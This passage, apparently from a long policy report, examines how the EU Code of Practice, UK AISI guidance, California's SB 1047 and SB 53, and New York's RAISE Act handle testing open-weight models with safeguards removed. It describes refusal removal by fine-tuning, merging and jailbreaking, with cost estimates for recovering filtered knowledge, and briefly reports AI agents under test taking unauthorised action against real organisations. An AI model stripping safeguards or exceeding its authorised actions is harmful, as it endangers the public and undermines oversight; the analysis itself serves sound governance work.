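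The requirement for state-of-the-art elicitation applies whoever the attacker is, so a company should not be able to make the tests easier by assuming an unskilled attacker.

### How a signatory has to test its safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test how well their safety mitigations work, including under "adversarial pressure". Its examples are fine-tuning attacks and jailbreaking (getting past a model's safeguards with cleverly written prompts).

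The breadth and depth of the tests depend on how much the decision to release the model relies on the mitigation. A company that justifies publishing a model by claiming that its refusals hold up must test those refusals thoroughly. If it doesn't rely on them, it has much less to test. This is sensible, but it assumes that a company may rely on its mitigations if the tests go well.

Testers must also consider whether anyone has circumvented or deactivated the mitigations, and how likely the mitigations are to become less effective. The TamperBench results suggest that refusal training in an open-weight model is likely to weaken.

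Measure 5.1 turns these tests into a standard. Mitigations must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", "taking into account the model's release and distribution strategy". The measure again gives fine-tuning attacks as an example of such pressure. The same refusal training can therefore be adequate for a closed model but inadequate for an open one. If a company offers only a chat app, its customers cannot retrain the model, so the refusals mainly have to withstand prompts, but once the weights are public, they also have to withstand retraining by anyone with the necessary computers.

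The measure's examples of mitigations include filtering training data, filtering inputs and outputs, training the model to refuse, and not publishing the weights at first. A company can therefore present a delay in publishing the weights as a safety measure.

### From the test results to a release decision

Each signatory writes its own criteria for acceptable risk. For the four risks that every signatory must consider, Measure 4.1 requires measurable tiers defined in terms of the model's capabilities. The signatory can add other metrics, such as estimates of risk, but it could not define a tier only by how often the model refuses requests. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached.

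The company then applies a safety margin, which must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that underestimated the model, and mitigations "being circumvented, deactivated, or subverted". NIST also suggested a margin, but the Code's explicit mention of deactivation could greatly affect the margin's size. If somebody is sure to deactivate the invented model's safeguards, the margin has to cover all 58 points between its scores of 4 and 62. The company then has to compare 62 with its danger line of 50, as it would under a removal assumption. If the company can show that deactivation is unlikely, a smaller margin may be enough.

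Under Measure 4.2, signatories "will only proceed" if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, then add mitigations and assess it again. NIST only advised developers to decide whether to modify or delay a deployment. For an open-weight model, the decision before publication matters most because the developer cannot take back the weights once they are released.

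The signatory explains its decision to the AI Office in a Model Report. Measure 7.3 requires this report to compare the systemic risks with mitigations in place to the risks "with the model fully elicited". For the invented model, the AI Office would see the risk at a score of 4 with mitigations and at a score of 62 with full elicitation.

The Code of Practice does not include the phrase "with the safeguards removed", so a signatory might claim that it had fully elicited the model's capabilities without removing its refusals. That claim would be hard to reconcile with the glossary, which describes elicitation as work to measure the full range of abilities that people can likely attain. The signatory must also describe the limitations of its safety mitigations and the foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. For an open-weight model that relies on refusals,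 one obvious condition is that somebody publishes a version without them.

| Treatment | Where the Code covers it | How firmly the Code requires it |
|---|---|---|
| As-shipped test | Measure 7.3, as one side of the comparison of risks | Required |
| Safeguards-off capability test | The glossary's "model"; elicitation under Appendix 3.2 | Required in substance, though not under that name |
| Safeguard robustness test | Appendix 3.3 and Measure 5.1 | Required, in proportion to reliance on the safeguard and in light of the release strategy |
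| Removal assumption | No express rule; the margin in Measure 4.1 must allow for deactivation | Depends on how the company weighs the evidence |

### Whether the Code amounts to a removal assumption

An official at the AI Office could argue that these clauses together require a company that publishes a model's weights to assume its safeguards will be removed. The company has to assess every version that contributes to the risk, including one without mitigations, and the people likely to misuse an open-weight model can retrain it. On this reading, refusals that do not survive retraining are not "sufficiently robust" for such a release, so the company can use only the capability score to show that the risk is acceptable. Signatories also agree to interpret the whole chapter in light of its purpose, which is to assess and mitigate systemic risk, and counting a safeguard that will be removed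 within days would do little to serve that purpose.

A company could argue that no clause requires signatories to disregard a safeguard. The safety margin must "take into account" deactivation of safeguards, but the Code does not set its size. Whether a safeguard is "sufficiently" robust depends on how much protection the company needs, which follows from its own acceptance criteria. CSET also notes that providers decide for themselves what level of risk is acceptable.

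The lawyer has the better reading of the text, but in practice the two readings differ only for safeguards that an attacker can remove with effort. Even a removal assumption allows credit for a safeguard that the expected attacker cannot remove. Suppose that removing a model's refusals takes a skilled team one week. Under a removal assumption, the company gets no credit for the refusals if the expected attackers include such a team. Under the Code, the company must estimate the probability of harm as well as its severity, so it could argue that a week of skilled work makes harm less likely and claim partial credit for the refusals.

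That argument is weak for an open-weight model because anyone can download and use the result of one team's work. The AI Office could reject it as poor risk estimation, but no sentence in the Code forbids it.

Under the Code, a signatory must assess more than the version of the model it ships. If it plans to publish the weights and rely on refusals, it must test whether the refusals withstand retraining. It must also report the fully elicited result to the AI Office, and it cannot release a model whose risk it has found unacceptable.

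The company still decides where to draw the line for unacceptable risk, how large a safety margin to leave, and how much credit to give a safeguard that is difficult to remove. The choice of line matters much more than the choice of credit, because a company can agree that its model scores 62 and still call that acceptable. Credit for safeguards matters little for open-weight models as long as retraining keeps defeating refusal training.

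The Code does not prohibit a company from changing its risk tiers just before a release, though doing so would attract attention. CSET is therefore only partly right to argue that companies cannot adjust their tolerance for risk at that point because they have to define the tiers in advance. A signatory must confirm its framework no later than four weeks after notifying the Commission of the model (which it can do before training starts) and no later than two weeks before the model goes on the market. But it can update the framework afterwards if it records what changed and why, and gives the AI Office the new version within five business days.

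### When someone who modifies a model becomes its provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, someone who removes the safeguards from another company's published model is unlikely to be legally responsible for assessing the more dangerous version that results. A person who modifies a model becomes the provider of the new version only if the change makes a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the compute used to train the original.

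If someone who modifies a model cannot find out or estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission uses the threshold for that class of model instead. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is then one third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

Removing safeguards costs far less than this. The guidelines note that training compute is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. Ordinary retraining leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the fraction depends only on the data:

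compute for the modification ÷ compute for the original ≈ new training data ÷ original training data

For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, a modifier would have to use more than 5 trillion new tokens to pass the one-third threshold. An attacker who ran 10,000 rounds of hostile training, each with 64 examples of 1,000 tokens, would use 640 million tokens, or about 0.004% of the original data. That is far more rounds than the several hundred that Casper and colleagues gave as the limit of the best defences, but the attacker would still need almost 8,000 times as many tokens to reach the threshold.

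The fixed limit of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP does not change this. It is easier to reach with a very large model, because each round of retraining uses more compute. But even for a model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on the same 15 trillion tokens with about 10^27 FLOP, the same 10,000 rounds would use about 4 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly one-eightieth of the limit. Methods that edit the weights directly, with no further training, use even less compute.

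Merging two models is a possible exception. Combining their weights takes very little compute, but the guidelines include the training compute of both models in the merged model's total. The Commission doesn't specify whether the second model's compute also counts as part of the modification. If it does, a merge alone could exceed the one-third threshold.

Compute is also a poor measure of the change made by removing refusals. Training on a lot of new data will probably make a model more capable, which is what the threshold is meant to detect. Removing refusals may add nothing to the model's underlying abilities and still raise the invented model's score from 4 to 62. Since the one-third test is only indicative, and the underlying rule includes a significant change in systemic risk, the Commission could in principle treat the person who removes a model's refusals as its provider.

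The Act would still not cover many of these people, because it applies only to those who supply a model in the course of a commercial activity. The Commission also shows little interest in pursuing those who make small changes. A spokesperson told The Stack, a technology news site, that businesses making small modifications should not be unduly burdened with all the obligations.

The original provider therefore remains the only company with a duty to assess the effects of removing safeguards with little compute. In explaining the threshold, the Commission reasons that a provider cannot reasonably foresee how a modification above one third will change the systemic risk. This suggests, though the Commission does not say so, that the provider should foresee the effects of smaller modifications. Otherwise, nobody would be responsible for assessing the model without its safeguards.

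### What the Code would make of the invented model

Suppose the invented model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and its developer has signed the Code and written the danger line of 50 into its framework. The model scores 62 with safeguards off, which is above the line, so the developer needs effective mitigations whether or not it publishes the weights.

If the developer keeps the model closed, it can test its refusals, filters and account monitoring against jailbreaking, and it also has to test them against fine-tuning if customers can fine-tune the model through its service. If the safeguards hold and the margin is adequate, the developer may find the risk acceptable and release the model, based mostly on the result of 4. It also reports the fully elicited result and protects the weights from theft under Commitment 6.

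If the developer wants to publish the weights, it can no longer count on the filters and account monitoring, and the refusals will probably fail the fine-tuning tests. The remaining risk is then close to that of a model scoring 62. That risk is unacceptable by the developer's own criteria, and Measure 4.2 rules out publication. The developer could offer the model through an API, or train a new version on filtered data and assess that version.

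The less cautious developer had a red team attack the model only through a chat app, then published the model because of the 4. It could defend this under NIST's draft, but it would be in breach of the Code because it relied on refusals that it had not tested in the way its release strategy required.

A shrewder developer would accept the score of 62 and raise its limit, for example from 50 to 65. It could argue that people can already download a model that scores 55, so the new one adds little risk. It could not use the Code's shortcut for models that are no riskier than an existing one, because 62 is clearly higher than 55. But it could still make the argument in its framework and its Model Report, and the Code sets no maximum for the limit.

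The AI Office could disagree, but perhaps only after the model is released. A signatory must submit its Model Report by the time it places the model on the market, but the Code does not make it wait for approval. If the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith, the signatory can send an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days later. The interim report must justify the release but can omit the comparison between the risks with mitigations and the risks with the model fully elicited. The AI Office might therefore first see the 62 three weeks after the weights went online. The Commission could then order a recall, which would remove the official download but not the copies people had already made.

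## What the UK institute and international bodies advise

The United Kingdom has no law on the safety of frontier models, so AISI's publications on removable safeguards are only advice. AISI is a government research body that tests models when companies agree to share them, and it cannot demand access or stop a release. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps in the country's approach, including a lack of definitions of acceptable risk, a lack of safety evidence before release, and insufficient safeguards for irreversible releases. The committee thinks a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm may be necessary. It also notes that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models, closed and open, outside British jurisdiction.

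AISI's advice addresses open weights more directly than NIST's draft does. AISI researchers have also tested training-data filtering, the safeguard most likely to keep working after a model's weights are published.

### Testing a model before publishing its weights

In its August 2025 post on open-weight models, AISI lists data filtering and full-access audits among the most important techniques. In a full-access audit, the auditors have the weights and can change the model as well as send it requests. AISI calls worst-case capability tests under adversarial fine-tuning (further training meant to bring out harmful abilities) "a crucial step for open-weight releases".

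This is a safeguards-off capability test, and unlike NIST's draft, AISI's post leaves no doubt that the developer has to retrain the model.

AISI is less definite about what should follow the audit. It says the audit should inform the release decision, and that keeping a high-risk system's weights private can be a strong defence. It does not say what test result makes a system high-risk, or whether a safeguard that survived some attacks may count in the model's favour. The developer of the invented model would learn that the model scores 62 and that withholding the weights is an option.

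The post also covers measures for a developer that does publish, such as releasing the model in stages, marking the weights so that investigators can trace copies, or replacing a withdrawn model with a safer one good enough to make the old one obsolete. Casper and colleagues, four of whom work at AISI, add that if a company stages a release by first letting customers fine-tune the model through its service, it will usually not want to restrict their training data, because it is trying to see how people would misuse the model once the weights are public.

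The worst case is hard to define because there is no standard procedure for testing a model under tampering. Most research is on fine-tuning, but people can also weaken safeguards by deleting parts of a model, merging it with another or compressing its weights. If every developer chooses its own attacks, some may build superficial safeguards that withstand those attacks but few others.

### A safety case that depends on hosting

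The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s other advice on safeguards fits closed models better. The institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists a February 2025 paper on principles for evaluating misuse safeguards and a May 2025 paper with an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting.

Under the principles, a developer has to do five things. It has to state what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop, describe the safeguards, collect evidence that they are good enough, plan how to reassess them after deployment, and justify its view that the evidence and the plan are sufficient. A developer of an open-weight model can do all of this, but reassessment is much less useful when the developer cannot fix the copies people already have, so the evidence has to be sufficient on the day of release.

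The example safety case is more detailed but has the same weakness. It is an argument that a hypothetical company's safeguards keep the risk low, even though its AI assistant could help people cause serious harm.

The company begins by having a red team try to misuse the assistant and estimate how much effort it takes to evade the safeguards. With a hosted assistant, an attacker may have to repeat that effort, because a trick that works for one request can fail for the next and the company can ban the account. Suppose, for illustration, that a harmful project needs 50 answers and each takes four hours to extract, for a total of 200 hours. An attacker who has the weights might instead spend 40 hours removing the refusals once, after which all 50 answers take almost no effort. If that person shares the result and 99 others use it, the effort averages 24 minutes per person. An estimate from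 a hosted assistant therefore cannot be applied to a published model, for which the red team has to measure how long the first capable person takes to remove the safeguards.

Next, the company enters its estimate into an "uplift model", which calculates how much the extra effort discourages misuse. The calculation still works after the AI model is published, but anyone who can find a modified copy then needs almost no extra effort, so the resulting risk is close to that of a model with no safeguards.

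The company then keeps updating the estimate while the assistant is in use. If someone discovers an easier way past the safeguards, the estimated risk goes up, and the company can fix the weakness or restrict the service before the risk becomes unacceptable. This step is impossible once others have copies of the weights, because the company can't see the misuse or fix those copies.

The last step is to combine all this into an argument that the risk is low. That argument loses most of its support if the model is open-weight, or if it is closed and then stolen. The developer could still argue that the model is not capable enough to cause the harm. In November 2024, AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments about hacking. The invented model's developer could not make one, since the model scores 62 against a danger line of 50, but it might be possible for a version that had never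 learned the dangerous material.

### Removing biology from a language model's training data

*Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, tested whether filtering training data can produce such a version. The team came from AISI, the University of Oxford and EleutherAI, a research group that builds open models. They removed biology text that could help someone make a biological weapon, then trained language models from scratch on the rest.

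The University of Oxford's *Study finds filtered data stops openly-available AI models from performing dangerous tasks* describes a multi-stage filter that used a list of keywords to pick out suspect documents and a machine-learning classifier to look for high-risk content. The filter removed about 8–9% of the data. Models trained on the filtered data did as well as unfiltered ones on common-sense and general science questions, but poorly on questions used as a proxy for knowledge of biological threats.

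The researchers then tried to put the knowledge back by training the filtered model on up to 25,000 papers about subjects such as virology and bioweapons, for 10,000 steps and over 300 million tokens. Oxford reports that the model withstood this, and that filtering was more than ten times as effective as the best earlier defences. By comparison, Casper and colleagues say that safeguards added after training withstand several hundred steps at most.

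It is not much of an obstacle in money, though. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, treat the 10,000 steps as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance on a model of 6.9 billion parameters. They estimate that one such run takes close to ten hours on a single high-end chip, or about $50. The rule of thumb for training compute gives a similar picture:

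6 × 6.9 billion parameters × 305 million tokens ≈ 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP

That is about a millionth of the compute at which the EU presumes that a model has systemic risk. In Oxford's announcement, Stephen Casper, one of the researchers, says the filtered model "had no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts". This claim is too strong if $50 of further training is enough for the model to acquire them. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has suitable documents and knows how to fine-tune a language model, and some attackers have neither the documents nor the skill.

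An attacker may not need to retrain the filtered model, because it could still answer questions about biological threats when given the relevant textbook or paper. Casper and colleagues think a model trained on the subject might still be better at finding and using the right papers, as human experts are, but they know of no direct test of this in large models.

Whether filtering works also depends on the subject and on how well the developer does it. Casper and colleagues report that it has worked for whole fields of science, but not for narrower scientific topics or for tendencies such as refusing harmful requests. Other researchers found that filtering had been ineffective in gpt-oss. Filtering is harder still for hacking, because attackers and defenders need mostly the same knowledge. It also has a downside for honest users. Casper and colleagues say the filter discarded many harmless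 documents, although Oxford describes it as removing only the relevant material. The filtering used less than 1% of the compute for training the model.

### The same safeguard in protein models

Filtering matters even more for specialised biological models, whose developers usually publish the weights. A protein language model learns from proteins' amino acid sequences, much as a chatbot learns from text, and can predict how a mutation will affect a protein. The same ability could help somebody design a more dangerous virus, so the developers of two well-known models, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, left viral data out of training. The UK AI Security Institute's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering to justify publishing weights.

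Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, tested that justification. They trained protein models of the same design in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. For each size, they trained one version on all the data and others on data with viral proteins removed. The filters ranged from removing only proteins from viruses that infect humans to removing all viral proteins and their close relatives.

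Filtering selectively reduced the models' performance on viruses. One test asked the models to rank mutations by their effect and compared the rankings with laboratory measurements, where a score of 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average score on viruses by 0.124 and left the score on other proteins almost unchanged. The effect of filtering grew with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the filtered versions improved only 36% as much as the unfiltered versions on viruses, but 99% as much on everything else.

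However, the loss varied widely between virus families. Most of it came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the score fell by 0.342. The score fell by only 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. Retroviruses were also the only family for which the researchers were confident that the largest model had become worse at this task. A developer that reported only the average loss could suggest that it had protected against viruses in general.

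Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins they had removed. This restored almost all of the lost performance. The most expensive case, predicting hidden parts of viral proteins with the largest model, took between 12 and 20 hours on one H100 (a chip widely used for AI) and cost $47 to $79. Restoring the ability to rank mutations took less than half as much compute. The retrained models became slightly worse on other proteins, which would matter little to an attacker interested in viruses.

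Even harmless training recovered some of the ability. When the researchers fine-tuned the filtered model only on laboratory results for non-viral proteins, its average score on viruses rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of the gap to the unfiltered model's score before fine-tuning. The same training also improved the unfiltered model, so the filtered one stayed behind. But a laboratory adapting the filtered model for ordinary work could partly undo the safeguard without meaning to.

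Scale AI, working with Princeton and other research groups, used a different method and reached a compatible result. It reports that dangerous knowledge may persist in the inner layers of filtered biological models such as Evo 2, and that common techniques can recover it.

The protein study may overstate or understate the effect of filtering. The team trained each version only once and used a model family that is relatively poor at predicting viral proteins. They trained for less time than the original developers, and the effect of filtering was still growing when they stopped, so filtering might weaken a fully trained model more. The tests measure prediction, and nobody has worked out how to translate a fall of 0.124 into a lower chance of a dangerous virus. The cost estimate leaves out the work of finding the sequences, though most of them are public.

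### How much credit filtering earns

The safeguards-off score already reflects any filtering of the training data, but the two studies show that it also depends on what testers do after removing the refusals. If they stop there, they measure only what the model learned from the filtered data and miss what an attacker could add.

Suppose the developer retrains the invented model on filtered data. The scores below are also invented, and the danger line is still 50.

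| What the attacker has | Test that matches it | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A copy without refusals | Remove the refusals | 30 |
| The relevant papers as well | Supply the papers with each task | 44 |
| A prepared training set and the skill to use it | Fine-tune on the filtered-out material | 58 |

An assessor may use the score of 30 only for attackers who will not look anything up, and anyone planning a serious attack seems unlikely to be in that group. The score of 44 is fairer for a person who has the papers but no technical help. It would support publication if the developer could show that nobody is likely to do the retraining and share the result. Otherwise, the score to compare with the line is 58, which is only four points lower than the original 62 despite the filtering.

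The cost of computing gives the assessor little reason to choose one of the lower scores, at least for small models. Difficulty getting the data is a better reason. Somebody who wants to restore a model's knowledge of public virus sequences can download them, but material that is secret or scattered across thousands of documents may take real expertise to assemble. Maiwald and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them. They found that removing some families of viruses had little effect on the models' performance on the others, which suggests that controlling data on a few dangerous families could work without hampering the rest of biology.

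Recovery also cost more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle in much larger ones. If it rose in proportion to the number of parameters, the $79 for a model of 3 billion would become about $26,000 for a model of a trillion. This is only a rough guide, because it extrapolates to a model more than 300 times larger and from protein models to text models. That cost would stop a casual misuser but not an organised group, which could then give the recovered model away.

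A developer that wants credit for filtering its training data should therefore make serious attempts to restore the missing knowledge, then publish the model's score with safeguards off and the data and effort those attempts required. Stating that it filtered the data is not enough.

### Best practice for frontier developers and international guidance

The British government has begun to turn some of the experience of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) into guidance that is closer to a standard. On September 22, 2026, the Prime Minister committed the country to work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) followed in October and sets out the practices that AISI thinks developers most urgently need. It emphasises risks that appear while a company is still developing a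 model, a natural concern after a year in which AI agents under test, including AISI's own, took unauthorised action against real organisations.

AISI writes in its August 2025 post that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements" for frontier developers, so the post cannot oblige a company to test its model with the safeguards off. AISI hopes that agreed practices could later inform formal technical standards, which would carry more weight. The post already contains the wording on open weights that such a standard would need, but guidance on how to use the test result in a release decision has yet to be written.

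The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviews the evidence for governments and does not recommend policies, so it neither requires testing without safeguards nor prohibits counting safeguards in a risk assessment. Its findings on open weights mostly support such a prohibition. However, one finding is that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, which a developer could cite to argue that safeguards deserve partial credit.

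Governments also cooperate on testing methods through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It completed its first best-practice document in July 2026, when members met in Seoul. The document doesn't cover safeguard testing or how to interpret results, so two institutes could follow it, test the same open-weight model, and still disagree about whether the model's refusals should count in a risk assessment.

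Even a fuller document would have limited reach, because China, where companies develop the most capable open-weight models, is not a member of the network. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States.

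## US state laws and federal commitments

The United States has no federal statute on the safety of frontier models. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes a state-led approach in which New York has joined California in regulating the most advanced models. SB 1047, a California bill that predates both states' laws, deals more directly with removed safeguards than any other American text. The legislature passed it in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

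### SB 1047 and modified copies

SB 1047 covered models that took more than 10^26 FLOP and more than $100 million to train, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws (*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)*, 2024). The compute threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk. By the same rule of thumb as before, a model trained on 15 trillion tokens would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach it. Many of the largest open-weight models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, which reduces the compute, so even a model with more parameters than that might fall below the threshold.

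The developer also had duties for "covered model derivatives", which included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies changed by fine-tuning or other means. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP, at a cost of more than $10 million, became the developer of a new model. Below that level, the original developer remained responsible. Removing refusals takes far less compute than this threshold or the EU's threshold for modified models.

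The clause on fine-tuned copies is badly drafted. Read literally, it covers a copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million, which would exclude nearly all copies fine-tuned to remove refusals. The drafters more likely intended the $10 million to be part of the upper limit, since fine-tuning that exceeded both figures created a new covered model.

The bill was clearer about what counts as a change. Its definition of "post-training modification" listed "removing safeguards against hazardous misuse" alongside fine-tuning and giving the model tools. Before training began, the developer had to write a safety protocol with a procedure for testing whether the model or its derivatives posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as a weapon that causes mass casualties or a cyberattack that does $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. The protocol also had to describe in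 detail how the tests assessed the risks of post-training modifications, which would have been hard for a developer that tested only the model as shipped.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model was reasonably capable of causing critical harm and keep records of its tests detailed enough for outsiders to replicate them. The developer could not release the model if there was an unreasonable risk that the model or a derivative would cause or materially enable such harm.

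This is closer to a removal assumption than anything in NIST's draft, but it falls short of one because the testing procedure could take safeguards into account "as appropriate" and the developer owed only reasonable care. The developer of the invented model could have published it and argued that its refusals were hard to remove. The developer would then have had to explain why it had not expected a copy that scores 62, and a court could have compared its protocol with those used by developers of similarly powerful models.

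Developers lose control of published copies, so the bill applied its shutdown and incident-reporting duties only to derivatives that the developer controlled. The release rule had no such limit, which is one reason opponents argued that the bill would in effect ban open weights.

### What a developer would have had to certify

The certification changed as the bill moved through the legislature. An analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee describes an early version with a "positive safety determination". It required a developer to reasonably exclude the possibility that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to having one, after allowing for a safety margin and post-training modifications. Refusals could hardly have helped, because retraining removes them. The invented model, which scored 62, would have failed, and a model that scored 45, just below the danger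 line of 50, might have failed too.

A positive determination would have spared the developer most of the bill's other duties. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee later proposed amendments that removed this "limited duty exemption", and the final bill instead required an annual statement of compliance. The developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, had to sign the statement and send it to the state's Attorney General. The statement had to assess what critical harms the model or its derivatives might reasonably cause, and the risk that following the safety protocol would not prevent them.

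The officer did not have to certify that the model was safe. The first statement was due within 30 days after release, so the Attorney General might have read about a dangerous derivative only after people had downloaded the weights.

### SB 53 and the duty to describe one's own tests

Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53, on September 29, 2025. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the 10^26 FLOP threshold but drops the cost condition. Most of the duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

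SB 53 does not contain SB 1047's terms for derivatives and post-training modifications, and does not mention testing a model with its safeguards off. It refers to protections as "mitigations" and does not distinguish those that still work after publication from those that do not.

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they approach ten subjects. These include how they set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, assess whether a model has reached them, apply mitigations based on the results, and review those mitigations when deciding whether to deploy. This is a disclosure requirement, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to assess what a model could do.

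Developers must also comply with their own frameworks, which narrows the difference. A developer that commits in its framework to testing capabilities with safeguards off has a legal duty to run that test, but it chooses which commitments to make.

There is a modest argument that SB 53 requires such a test anyway. The framework must cover whether a model "has capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk", and then the mitigations that follow from the answer. Refusals are themselves a mitigation, so a developer that tests only with refusals switched on has skipped the first step. This reading is sensible, but SB 53 has no equivalent of the EU Code's glossary to support it.

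The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national and international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". Voluntary guidance could gain legal force this way. If a company's framework says that it retrains every open-weight model adversarially before release, as AISI recommends, California can enforce that commitment.

Developers must also publish a transparency report for each new model no later than the day they deploy it. Under SB 53, deploying a model includes making it available to others for "modification" or "copying", so posting the weights counts as deployment. A large developer must use the report to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. The required contents do not include which version of the model the testers used.

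| Question | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (in force) |
|---|---|---|
| Which version must the developer assess? | The model and its derivatives | Whichever its framework specifies |
| Does the text mention removing safeguards? | Yes, as a post-training modification | No |
| What could stop a release? | An unreasonable risk of critical harm, including from derivatives | Only the developer's own framework |
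| What must an officer sign? | An annual statement of compliance | Nothing |

### Whether harm from a modified copy counts under SB 53

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model, including its deployment, will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or evaded the control of its developer or user.

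On a natural reading, harm from a modified copy counts. A copy with its refusals removed is still a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, and the developer deployed it for others to modify. Thousands of models without safeguards are already online, so a developer could hardly call the removal unforeseeable. But it could argue that the person who retrained the model contributed to the harm and that its own contribution was not material. That argument would have been harder to make under SB 1047, which explicitly named derivatives.

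Someone who removes a model's safeguards takes on none of the duties in SB 53, because the law, like the EU's guidelines, bases those duties on the computing power used for training.

The definition has a large gap for hacking because it counts a cyberattack only if the model carries it out with no meaningful human oversight. If someone removed a model's safeguards and then directed it step by step through an attack on a hospital, they would be providing that oversight, so the attack would not count. The definition sets no such condition for biological weapons, so a model's score with safeguards removed matters more for that risk.

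SB 53 also excludes risks from information that anyone could find in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, the act's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer therefore cannot use this exclusion merely because an older open-weight model already gives the same answers.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that legislators amend it, and signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. The act applies to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating" in the state, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

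The original RAISE Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. The final version adopts California's definition of a covered model, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also defines a large developer by revenue, with the same $500 million figure listed in AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. Large developers must publish frameworks that explain how they set thresholds for catastrophic risk, according to Davis Polk's *New York Joins California in Regulating Development of Frontier AI Models*. The amended act follows California's so closely that it probably also lets developers choose which version of a model to test.

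Modified models came up in the negotiations over the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) quotes Hochul's signing memo, which says that when a developer reports an incident involving a model modified by "an unaffiliated third party", it may describe the limits of what it knows about the incident. This implies that incidents involving copies altered by others can be reportable, a point that has to be inferred from SB 53. But this reporting happens after harm has occurred, and the memo's discussion does not require developers to test altered copies before release.

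New York could still go further than California without passing another law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the amended act gives the state's Department of Financial Services broad powers to make and enforce rules. Requiring developers to state in their frameworks whether they tested with safeguards off would be a modest use of those powers, although a company might challenge the rule as going beyond the act.

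### Federal policy on open weights and testing

Federal policy since 2025 has encouraged open weights without specifying how developers should test them. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, promotes open-weight models as useful to startups and researchers and for American influence abroad, and leaves the choice between open and closed release to the developer. It gives CAISI a role in evaluating frontier models for national security risks, but does not require developers to run a particular test before publishing weights.

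President Trump added a review process by executive order on June 2, 2026. According to Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the National Security Agency runs classified benchmarks to identify the models the process covers, and the order disclaims any power to license models. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) explains that developers may give the government access for up to 30 days before release. This review process is separate from the voluntary agreements under which companies share models with CAISI.

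The administration kept the framework for these reviews private. In August, Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit their models. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework. Without the text, outsiders cannot tell whether the agency's testers remove a model's refusals before running the benchmarks.

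The government has used export controls as well as voluntary review. In June it imposed them on two Anthropic models, which effectively took the models off the market until the company had strengthened security, according to Fortune's *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Such controls would do little to restrict an open-weight model that people had already downloaded.

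### The White House Accord and its deadlines

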